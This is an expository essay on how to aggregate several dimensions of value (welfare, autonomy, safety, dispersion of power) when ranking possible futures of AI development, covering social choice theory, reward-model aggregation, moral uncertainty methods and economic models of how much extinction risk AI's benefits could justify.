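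A ratio scale gives more information, because 90 is 1.8 times 50 in any unit. Suppose an analyst measures welfare by life expectancy and dispersion of power by the number of independent organisations able to build advanced AI. Future A offers 80 years and 4 organisations, and future B offers 70 years and 12 organisations. Adding the numbers puts A ahead, 84 to 82. If the analyst measures life expectancy in decades, adding puts B ahead, 19 to 12. Multiplying puts B ahead in both units, 840 to 320 in years and 84 to 32 in decades.

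A weighted product of two scores has the form *v*₁^*a* × *v*₂^*b*, where the exponents *a* and *b* are the weights. Multiplying every score on the first dimension by a positive number *k* multiplies every option's overall score by *k*^*a*, which cannot change the ranking. In a weighted sum, the same change multiplies only one of the terms, so it can change the ranking.

An analyst who switched from measuring life expectancy in years to decades could keep the sum the same by multiplying its weight by ten. But someone must first have decided how many years of life one more organisation is worth, and that decision makes the units comparable. People supply this information when they answer the questions in swing weighting.

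Multiplying the dimensions together avoids comparing their units, because only proportional changes matter. But with equal exponents, doubling the number of organisations makes up for halving life expectancy, which few people would accept. So a product can be a bad rule even when the scales permit it. The exponents also need a justification, just as ordinary weights do.

A product also requires true zeros, which the invented scores lack. With the geometric mean, Paced beats Fast by 64.4 to 57.3. If an analyst moved the zero of the welfare scale up by 30 points, Paced's welfare score would fall to 20 and Fast's to 60, and Fast would win by 51.8 to 51.2. This change would not affect the ranking under a weighted sum, because every future would lose the same amount. Multiplying the probability of survival by the quality of the surviving world is easier to justify. Probabilities have a fixed scale,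 and if quality has a true zero, changing its unit does not affect the ranking.

The dimensions of AI development are probably measured on different types of scale. Catastrophic risk is a probability, life expectancy has a ratio scale, and we may only be able to rank levels of autonomy. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel argue that an impossibility theorem for such mixtures depends on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation. They don't offer their own method of aggregation, and suspect that no single method suits every case.

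An assessor could also avoid the cycle by grading each future as excellent, good, fair or poor on each dimension and ranking the futures by their median grade. Suppose that a score of 80 or more is excellent, 60 to 79 is good and 40 to 59 is fair. On welfare, autonomy and safety, Fast then has a median of fair, while Paced and Centralised tie at good, so there is no cycle. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) discusses grading as a way to choose between scientific theories.

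However, median grading works only if "good" is an equally demanding standard on every dimension. If a stricter assessor calls a safety score of 70 only fair, Paced's median drops to fair and Centralised wins alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if voters' thresholds for grades may vary widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

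Okasha concludes from Sen's work that richer information can remove Arrow's obstacle but leaves many acceptable rules and no obvious way to choose between them, which was Kuhn's original problem.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 appears to single out one rule, the weighted sum. Harsanyi was combining the preferences of people, but the mathematics also covers dimensions. The theorem is about gambles, such as a policy with a 50% chance of leading to Fast and a 50% chance of leading to Paced. It makes three assumptions:

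1. On each dimension, gambles rank by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. Gambles also rank by expected utility overall.
3. Two gambles that are equally good on every dimension are equally good overall.

It follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities on the dimensions, plus a constant:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*

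If a gamble that is better on one dimension and no worse on any other is always better overall, the weights can all be positive.

By the third assumption, a gamble's overall utility depends only on its utility on each dimension. An even gamble between two futures has a utility halfway between theirs on every dimension, and by the second assumption its overall utility is also halfway between theirs. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages, so the formula for overall utility must be linear.

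The theorem proves that weights exist for anyone whose overall ranking meets the assumptions, but it does not determine what they are. The weights only describe a ranking the person must already have. Someone who cares mainly about welfare and someone who cares mainly about safety can both satisfy all three assumptions and still disagree about Fast and Centralised as much as before. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer equal weights, because the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, and doubling the numbers on one scale halves the weight needed to represent the same ranking.

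The third assumption is also more restrictive than it looks. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether welfare and autonomy are both high or both low. In another, it decides which of them is high and which is low. Both gambles give each dimension an even chance of being high, so the assumption implies that the gambles are equally good overall. But someone who thinks welfare is worth little without autonomy will prefer the first, and someone who most wants to avoid a world with neither will prefer the second. Representing either preference requires a formula that includes a product, like the one for catastrophic risk.

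Sen raised a further objection, which the economist John Weymark developed. Utilities that represent choices between gambles also reflect attitudes to risk, so they need not measure how much welfare or autonomy a future contains. A weighted sum of these utilities may therefore not be a weighted sum of the quantities people care about.

### When the assessors disagree as well

So far, each dimension has had a single ranking or score. In practice, people disagree about those too, and combining their opinions creates another problem. Suppose three assessors must decide whether a course of AI development is acceptable. They agree that it is acceptable only if it does well enough on welfare, autonomy and safety.

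| Assessor | Welfare | Autonomy | Safety | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Jonas | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Adele | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

A majority finds that the course passes on every dimension, so it is acceptable by the agreed standard, yet all three assessors reject it. This is a version of the discursive dilemma, which grew out of Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's work on courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, count all assessors equally, treat each question separately and in the same way, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

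The panel can vote on the dimensions and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly. Voting on the dimensions gives the public a decision with reasons that support it, which matters if the panel must apply the same standard again. But here it would approve something that every member considers unacceptable. It also rewards dishonesty, because Mira could change the majority on welfare by falsely reporting a fail, and so get the rejection she wants. Voting on the verdict avoids both problems, but the panel can't explain its decision with its own findings.

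Averaging assessors' scores and weights separately can produce a total well below the one that every assessor reached. Suppose one assessor gives a future 100 for welfare and 0 for safety, with weights of 0.9 on welfare and 0.1 on safety. Another gives it 0 for welfare and 100 for safety, with weights of 0.1 on welfare and 0.9 on safety. Each assessor's total is 90, but if the panel averages their scores and their weights before calculating, the total is 50. This cannot happen when all the assessors use the same weights, because averaging the scores then gives the same result as averaging the totals.

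### Who counts, and how to ask them

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single combined view for AI to discover. Some researchers hope to avoid choosing values for AI by having it follow society's combined values, but designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the decisions determine how it would work out which values to follow.

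The question of who counts can matter more than all the others. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Anyone who gives AI systems a vote also has to account for how easily they can be copied. Haggstrom's objection that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations is also about who counts.

The choice of how to measure people's values isn't neutral either. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Part of the variation reflected what people were valuing, but much of it seemed to come from the method of measurement. A survey and a driving record would also give opposite values for someone who says people should drive slowly to protect the environment but drives fast.

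Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people can tamper with each of the three decisions. They can give only their allies a say, ask loaded questions or draw voting districts to suit themselves. At the extreme, they could kill those who disagree, and a system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the killers' values. Judging which kinds of influence are legitimate requires a standard that does not come from the combined values.

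Baum thinks these difficulties weaken the case for basing AI's values on social choice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues start from similar questions but argue that developers need social choice theory because they are already combining people's views, often without saying how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, their conflicting choices still have to be combined into a single score for each response.

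The choice of voting rule can change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count selects C. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, selects A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle of pairwise majorities and selects B.

They also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters. People would compare an AI's responses and explain their choices using a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately, and then to combine the ratings. This would at least make the weighting visible, although Arrow's theorem would still apply if the system used only rankings.

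Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard ways of training models on human feedback already use the Borda count implicitly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that under ideal conditions the standard reward model ranks responses as the Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking favours widely acceptable responses over those that divide opinion. Adding near-copies of one response can also change the scores of others, much as a duplicate plan can change the winner in the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

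Real reward models must also generalise from a limited number of comparisons, which can make them worse than the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can violate even weak Pareto by scoring a response above one that everyone prefers to it. This can happen because the model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, and it may get the unanimous comparison wrong to fit the rest.

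Pairwise choices also reveal too little about how strongly people feel. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses can look the same as one that is strongly and evenly divided. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them. This illustrates Sen's lesson that a little more information from each person makes many more rules available.

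Halpern and colleagues discuss handling majority cycles with *maximal lotteries*, which choose at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative can beat the lottery on average. In the cycle among Fast, Paced and Centralised, each future gets a one-third chance. That may suit a chatbot, which can vary its answers over millions of conversations so that no group always loses. But humanity will get only one future, so the people who lost the draw would have to live with the result.

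## Ranking futures when the weights are disputed

People who cannot agree on how much safety counts against welfare may still agree on some rankings. Amartya Sen's intersection approach identifies these by ranking one option above another only if the first has the higher total under every set of weights that someone could reasonably hold. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow Sen in arguing that such rankings can guide practical decisions. They mention pandemic response and global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

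### What every set of weights supports

Suppose a committee accepts any weights for the four dimensions as long as none is below 0.2. That leaves 0.2 to share out. Total scores change linearly with the weights, so the committee only needs to check the four extreme cases, in which one dimension gets all the spare weight.

| Dimension with a weight of 0.4 | Fast | Paced | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
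| Welfare | 66 | 62 | 56 |
| Autonomy | 58 | 66 | 50 |
| Safety | 56 | 66 | 60 |
| Dispersion of power | 60 | 66 | 44 |

Paced has a higher total than Centralised in every row, so the committee can rank it higher without agreeing on the weights. Fast beats Paced when welfare gets the extra weight and loses otherwise. It beats Centralised except when safety gets the extra weight. The committee therefore can't rank Fast against either one while the weights are disputed.

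One more point of welfare would add between 0.2 and 0.4 to Fast's total. The improved version, Fast-plus, ranks above Fast, but the gain is too small to settle how it ranks against Paced or Centralised. This is the small-improvement pattern. It would appear even if every committee member had a complete ranking and the members merely disagreed, so it does not show that the futures are on a par or that "better" is vague.

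### Who sets the bounds

Whoever chooses the minimum weight can decide whether the committee reports a full ranking or none. If the minimum falls from 0.2 to 0.15, safety can have a weight of 0.55, which puts Centralised ahead of Paced by 67.5 to 67, and the committee cannot rank any two futures. If it rises to 0.23, the ranking is complete, with Paced first, Fast second and Centralised last.

The committee could instead use the weights its members hold. But a single member who puts 0.7 on safety and 0.1 on each of the other three criteria would remove the only ranking the others agreed on, because that member scores Centralised at 75 and Paced at 68. Anyone whose weights count can block a ranking, so disputes about the ranking become disputes about whose weights are reasonable.

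A less arbitrary way to narrow the weights is to ask people for comparisons they find easy, without asking them to name any weights. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* describes a method called GRIP, which collects people's preferences between a few familiar options, including how strong those preferences are, and keeps every scoring formula that fits the answers. Suppose the whole committee agrees that raising safety from 40 to 70 is worth more than raising welfare from 50 to 90. Paced must then rank above Fast, because Paced is also ahead on autonomy and dispersion.

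Other methods turn limited information into one set of weights. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) surveys formulas that need only the order of importance. Suppose the committee agrees on the order safety, welfare, dispersion, autonomy. The *rank sum* formula gives them weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1, and Paced beats Centralised by 64 to 63. The *rank order centroid* averages all the weights consistent with the order, which gives about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, and Centralised wins by 70 to 65. Given only this order, the intersection approach ranks no pair of futures, which is less helpful but does not hide the fact that the result depends on the choice of formula.

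Leaving pairs of futures unranked does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, because *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* proves that similar results hold even when some options cannot be compared. The intersection approach avoids the theorem because it uses scores and weights, not just rankings.

### Acting on a partial ranking

Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that a government may have to act before it has finished ranking its options. He distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no available option beats. Sen's lecture *Reason and Justice* holds that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying an optimal option. With a minimum weight of 0.2, Fast and Paced are both maximal and neither is optimal. The government may choose either, but not Centralised, because Paced beats it.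 If Fast-plus became available, Fast would be ruled out too.

This rule can permit an option that nobody would put first. For example, a future might score 69 for welfare, 59 for autonomy, 54 for safety and 64 for dispersion, one point below the midpoint between Fast and Paced on every dimension. It is unranked against both, so it is maximal, yet under any permitted weights either Fast or Paced has a higher total. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that would exclude this future, because it allows only options that are best under at least one permitted set of weights. Levi's rule suits one person who is unsure of the weights, but it is less obviously right for a divided committee, whose members might all prefer the middling future to their opponents' favourite.

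### The money-pump objection

A money pump is a series of trades that someone is willing to make one by one but that together leave them worse off. One example is the sequence that John Broome found puzzling, in which a government trades Fast-plus for Paced and later Paced for Fast. Each switch is between unranked options, so a rule that allows any maximal option permits both, and the government loses a point of welfare without gaining anything in return. It could lose another point the same way next year. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options.

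One reply is that the rule permits these trades without requiring them. Someone with cyclical preferences would want to make each trade, but a government with a partial ranking can decline. Critics answer that a good rule should not even permit a guaranteed loss.

If the government can see both decisions coming, it can compare whole plans. Keeping Fast-plus is better than switching twice, so the government should rule out switching twice from the start. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the government can follow a further rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Fast-plus, it would then refuse Fast and stay with Paced.

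This blocks the money pump but makes the choice depend on the past. Two governments could face the same choice between Paced and Fast, and only the one that had once turned down Fast-plus would have to refuse Fast. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending money-pump arguments, holds that options no longer available should make no difference to what is rational. But people often treat the past as relevant, and a government can easily keep a record of what it has turned down. The greater difficulty is that a newly elected government may not feel bound by its predecessor's choices. A complete ranking would not solve that problem, since voters can replace a government that weights welfare heavily with one that weights safety heavily, and later change their minds.

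### Opaque sweetening

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a harder case, known as opaque sweetening. In a version with the three futures, a government must fund one of two research programmes, North or South. A coin toss has already determined which future each programme will lead to, but the government does not know the result.

| Coin | North leads to | South leads to |
|---|---|---|
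| Heads | Fast, with one extra point of welfare | Paced |
| Tails | Paced, with one extra point of welfare | Fast |

According to one plausible principle, the government should choose by comparing the programmes' prospects. Both offer an even chance of Fast and of Paced, but North adds a point of welfare either way, so the government should choose North. According to another principle, the government doesn't have to choose North if it knows that learning all the facts would give it no more reason to choose North than South. If the coin landed heads, North leads to Fast-plus and South to Paced, which are unranked. If it landed tails, the two outcomes are also unranked. The government therefore knows that a fully informed adviser would not call North better, and on this principle it may choose South.

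Hare favours the first principle. The intersection approach supports him if the committee applies it to average totals, because North's average is 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than South's under every permitted set of weights. Defenders of the second principle can object that this ranking would disappear once anyone looked at the coin, whichever side was up. Real decisions about AI are nearly always between programmes with uncertain results, so people who use a partial ranking need to say whether they are ranking prospects or outcomes.

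### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The intersection approach counts every permitted set of weights equally, even if someone finds one much more plausible than another. People who are unsure which moral view is right can use this extra information. The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it at book length. It has four steps:

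1. List the moral views that might be right.
2. Give each view a credence, meaning the probability that it is right.
3. Score every option according to each view.
4. Multiply each score by the view's credence, add up the results for each option and choose the highest total.

Suppose someone has 60% credence in a view that puts a weight of 0.7 on welfare and 0.1 on each other dimension, and 40% credence in a view that puts 0.7 on safety instead.

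| | Fast | Paced | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-heavy view (60%) | 78 | 56 | 63 |
| Safety-heavy view (40%) | 48 | 68 | 75 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 66 | 60.8 | **67.8** |

Following only the more probable view would mean choosing Fast. This method ranks Centralised first because Fast scores so badly on the safety-heavy view. Both views are weighted sums of the same scores, so the method in effect averages their weights, giving 0.46 for welfare, 0.34 for safety and 0.1 for each of the others.

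The calculation assumes that a point is worth the same on both views. If each point on the safety-heavy view were worth only half a point on the other, Fast would win by 56.4 to 52.8. It is hard to see what could settle the exchange rate. For example, total utilitarians want the largest sum of well-being and average utilitarians want the highest average, so they disagree about whether to halve average well-being to quadruple the population. Neither theory contains a common unit for comparing how wrong each side thinks the other's choice is. Several philosophers think such comparisons are never or almost never possible.

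Even with a common unit, views on which the stakes are enormous can dominate the result, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but give the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the most natural way of comparing the two views, that person should not lie even to save billions of people. Similarly, a one-in-a-million credence in a view on which losing human autonomy is a trillion times worse than any other harm could determine the answer to every question about AI.

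On one understanding of the method, even a tiny credence in a theory that finds most options incomparable makes all options incomparable overall. Someone who takes Joseph Raz's account of incomparable options seriously might then get no verdict on the three futures, however confident they are in other views.

### Variance normalisation

One way to reduce both problems is to put the views on a common scale by assumption. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving each view's scores the same variance, a measure of their spread. To do this, one subtracts the view's average score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The credences then weight the new scores.

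| | Fast | Paced | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-heavy view (60%) | 1.34 | −1.05 | −0.29 |
| Safety-heavy view (40%) | −1.37 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | **0.26** | −0.48 | 0.22 |

Fast now wins, because the safety-heavy view's original scores were more spread out and normalising shrinks them more.

Equalising the variance of each view's scores is meant to give equally probable views equal influence on the choice. A view that scores all options the same has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how much a view's scores vary. Simpler methods do worse, such as scoring every view's best option 1 and its worst 0. Suppose Sophie uses that method, has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, and otherwise accepts a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A lie is then as bad on the first view as those ten billion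 lives are on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Equalising the variance gives the absolute ban less influence, because that view puts nearly all options at one extreme or the other.

The table normalises over the three futures alone, which makes the result fragile. Adding an exact copy of Paced, the last-placed future, changes the averages and standard deviations, and Centralised then beats Fast by 0.39 to 0.32. Normalising separately for each decision can also produce cycles, and it prevents any view from treating one decision as more important than another. The paper therefore recommends normalising over all the decisions a person might face. A view could then treat the arrival of advanced AI as far more important than an ordinary budget decision. But people would need to know roughly how the options compare with everything else they might ever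 choose between, and the paper admits that they often will not know this.

A footnote suggests, more speculatively, that the same technique could combine incommensurable goods such as well-being and the environment. If an analyst applied it to the four dimensions using only the available futures, a dimension on which those futures hardly differed would have as much influence as one on which they differed greatly, a mistake that swing weighting is designed to prevent.

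### Moral parliaments

Another response is to replace the calculation with a negotiation. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support on different issues and vote. They believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so someone using the model never has to act on a less popular option that won by chance. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor that seemed "to get things roughly right".

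Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has a 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie, and a 30% credence that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favours linguine with clams. She gives 10% to a view that also counts the welfare of clams, which favours lentil curry, and 20% to a view that forbids pork. The pie is best on her most probable view, though she is 60% sure that eating it is wrong. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to agree on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

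The same reasoning applies to the two views about AI. Without a deal, the 60 welfare-heavy delegates expect a 60% chance of Fast and a 40% chance of Centralised, worth 72 on their own scale. The 40 safety-heavy delegates value that lottery at 58.8. Both groups would gain from a modified version of Fast that scores 80 for welfare, 55 for autonomy, and 60 for both safety and dispersion, which is worth 73.5 to the first group and 61.5 to the second. They can make this bargain only if someone thinks of the fourth future. If the delegates can vote only on the original three, no deal is better than the lottery for both sides, and Fast wins.

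A parliament doesn't compare stakes across views, so a view on which everything is enormously important gets no extra seats for that. But Newberry and Ord acknowledge that its decisions can form cycles, as with majority voting. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can also make a series of choices that is worse, on every view, than another series, much as in a money pump. Putting all decisions into one negotiation removes that problem but makes the negotiation impossibly complicated.

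Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool for deciding how to spend charitable money. Users assign seats to worldviews, which differ on questions such as whether animals matter, how much future people count and how much risk to accept. The tool scores 19 invented projects according to each worldview and offers several ways to combine the results. In one test, the researchers used a 2019 survey of moral views to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. They gave about two-thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism and compared nine projects.

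Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, while a bargaining method spread the money most widely. In another test, multiplying the value of a campaign against existential threats by ten made that campaign a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and bargaining, but not under approval voting. The researchers also found it hard to agree on the numbers describing each worldview and project. The tool is therefore better for finding out which assumptions drive a recommendation than for deciding what to fund.

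Dividing money between moral views is also easier than compromising over AI as a whole. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant in which each moral view gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to their credence in it. A donor can give 60% to one cause and 40% to another, but humanity can't split itself between Fast and Centralised in this way.

### Adding or multiplying

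Bargaining theory offers a more exact model of compromise. For each option, one takes what each party would gain compared with the *disagreement point*, the result if negotiations failed, and multiplies the gains together. This is the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. If the parties are moral views with different credences, each gain has the credence as its exponent:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

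Here *u* is the option's value according to a view, *d* is the value of the disagreement point and *p* is the credence.

Suppose three equally large groups must choose between two health plans. Plan A cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the other two. Plan B cuts it by $51 for everyone. Adding the savings favours plan A, by 203 to 153. Multiplying them favours plan B, by 132,651 (51 × 51 × 51) to 10,201 (1 × 101 × 101).

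Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, used numbers like these to test which rule people prefer. They asked US adults to choose the "best compromise" from three proposals that would change waiting times, travel times, medical costs or years of life for three groups. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both.

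In the main set of cases where the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers given without charts matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product. The highest figure came from people who saw only the area chart, which should have nudged them towards the sum. The product also did better than rules that subtract a penalty for inequality or consider only the worst-off group.

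The results without charts are less reliable, because when both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of answers given without charts picked it, little more than the 33% expected from guessing. The main cases also used only gains of 1, 51 and 101, so in many of them one group got almost nothing. And people asked for the best compromise may prefer a more equal option than they would if asked for the best outcome. The study is good evidence that Americans dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but it did not cover how to combine different moral views or dimensions of value.

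The Nash product's ranking also depends on the disagreement point. If all three groups already had a $100 reduction and the analyst counted total savings, plan A would win under multiplication too, by 4,080,501 to 3,442,951. In a real negotiation, the disagreement point can be what would happen if talks failed, but moral views do not negotiate, so somebody has to choose the point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss several candidates in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* and find none clearly right. With some choices, a view with a credence of 1% can still determine the outcome, so the Nash product does not fully prevent fanaticism.

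When moral views bargain, the result can depend on whether choices are made separately or together. Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which gives far more weight to the second choice, and common-sense morality, which gives far more weight to the first. If she treats the choices separately, maximising the Nash product means tossing a coin for each. If she combines them, each view can decide the choice to which it gives more weight, so she kills nobody and funds work on extinction risk. A legislature that voted on AI safety and AI surveillance in separate bills could miss a similar bargain.

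The Nash product can also rank a coin toss between two extremes no lower than an option halfway between them, because both give each view the same expected value. Few people who want a compromise would be satisfied with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

### Who assigns the seats

One person can set the number of delegates according to their own credences, but when a group uses the method, somebody has to decide whose credences count. Rethink Priorities offers to build parliaments for particular users and notes that the seats may reflect how much weight different stakeholders should have. A small change in credence can change which future is chosen. With the two views about AI, maximising expected choiceworthiness selects Centralised if the welfare-heavy view has 60% of the credence, but Fast if it has 65%.

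The result also depends on the list of views. Rethink Priorities ran some tests with equal seats for every worldview in the tool. Under that rule, a designer who divided utilitarianism into three versions would triple its seats, just as splitting welfare into health and prosperity increases its weight. Dividing the original seats among the three versions would avoid this, but only if everyone agreed on how many seats utilitarianism should have. The parliament can't settle that question by voting, because the seats must be allocated before any vote.

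## Judging AI by one number: economic output, life-years and the probability of doom

If analysts could measure every effect of AI in the same unit, nobody would need to argue about weights or seats in a moral parliament. Economists often convert effects into money or utility, a number for how good an outcome is. Other analysts count years of life, or look only at the probability of disaster. With a single unit, analysts can calculate how much risk of extinction is worth accepting. The answers below range from under 2% to 97%, depending mainly on the unit and what the analyst counts.

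### Economic growth against extinction

The most familiar single number for judging a technology is its effect on economic output. Output alone can't show how much danger extra growth would justify, so the economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), converted both the growth and the danger into utility.

Let *U*₀ be the total utility people can expect without advanced AI, and *U*₁ the total with it if they survive. Extinction counts as zero. If AI carries a one-off probability *x* of killing everyone, using it is worthwhile when

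(1 − *x*) × *U*₁ > *U*₀

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁. A future twice as good as the present course would justify a risk of up to 50%, while one 5% better would justify a risk of just under 5%.

To calculate the two totals, Jones has to assume a curvature for the utility function, meaning how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, while with a curvature of 2, the gains shrink so fast that utility never rises above a fixed limit.

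Jones uses American figures to set that ceiling. A year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. That value is 6 at today's consumption and approaches the ceiling of 7 as consumption grows without limit.

Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so future utility loses 2% of its value annually. Per person alive today, the totals are

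*U*₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

*U*₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The term 7/0.02 is the value of receiving 7 every year forever. The other term subtracts 1/*c*, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table shows Jones's results for other assumptions, including an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

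| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. In this model, an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does.

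Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the break-even risk. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. If AI doesn't change mortality, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves mortality, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, partly because longer lives mean more people are alive at any time. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50%. A reader who doubts that a larger population is better in itself has no reason to accept that figure.

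Small changes in the estimated danger can matter just as much. In another of Jones's models, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction and the curvature is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years. Humanity ends up 55 times richer if it survives, but the total risk of extinction is one in three. If the annual risk is 2%, the best choice is never to start. Jones made up both risks for illustration and thinks either could be right.

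### What the curvature stands for

Economists can estimate curvature from how people save, invest and insure themselves. Jones's formula uses the same number to calculate how much extinction risk humanity should accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar formula, acknowledges this extrapolation as an important caveat. It also warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy the technology. A calculation with low curvature might then predict what they will do, but it wouldn't show that everyone else should accept their decision.

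The model also gives everyone the same consumption. Suppose AI raised average consumption tenfold overnight and changed nothing else. With a curvature of 2 and equal shares, a year of life would be worth 6.9, and the break-even risk would be 13%. If a tenth of the population received the entire gain, output would be the same, but the average year would be worth about 6.1 and the break-even risk would be 1.6%.

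Jones points out that rich and poor people would feel differently about the gamble, because a poor person gains more from extra consumption and so has reason to accept a higher risk. But extinction would kill everyone, so society can't let each person choose their own level of risk, as it can with dangerous jobs.

### Putting a price on the risk

Governments already compare small risks of death with money, using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk and should not be read as the sum a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

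In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI. A 1% risk of death multiplied by $10 million comes to $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of output a year to reduce it. By comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

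The 5% figure is an upper limit on what removing the whole risk would be worth. The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and would be zero if safety research had no effect. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified under most of the assumptions tried, even if future generations are given no weight.

This is compatible with accepting a fairly high risk, as in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A patient may reasonably agree to an operation with a 5% risk of death and still pay a lot for a surgeon who can reduce it to 4%.

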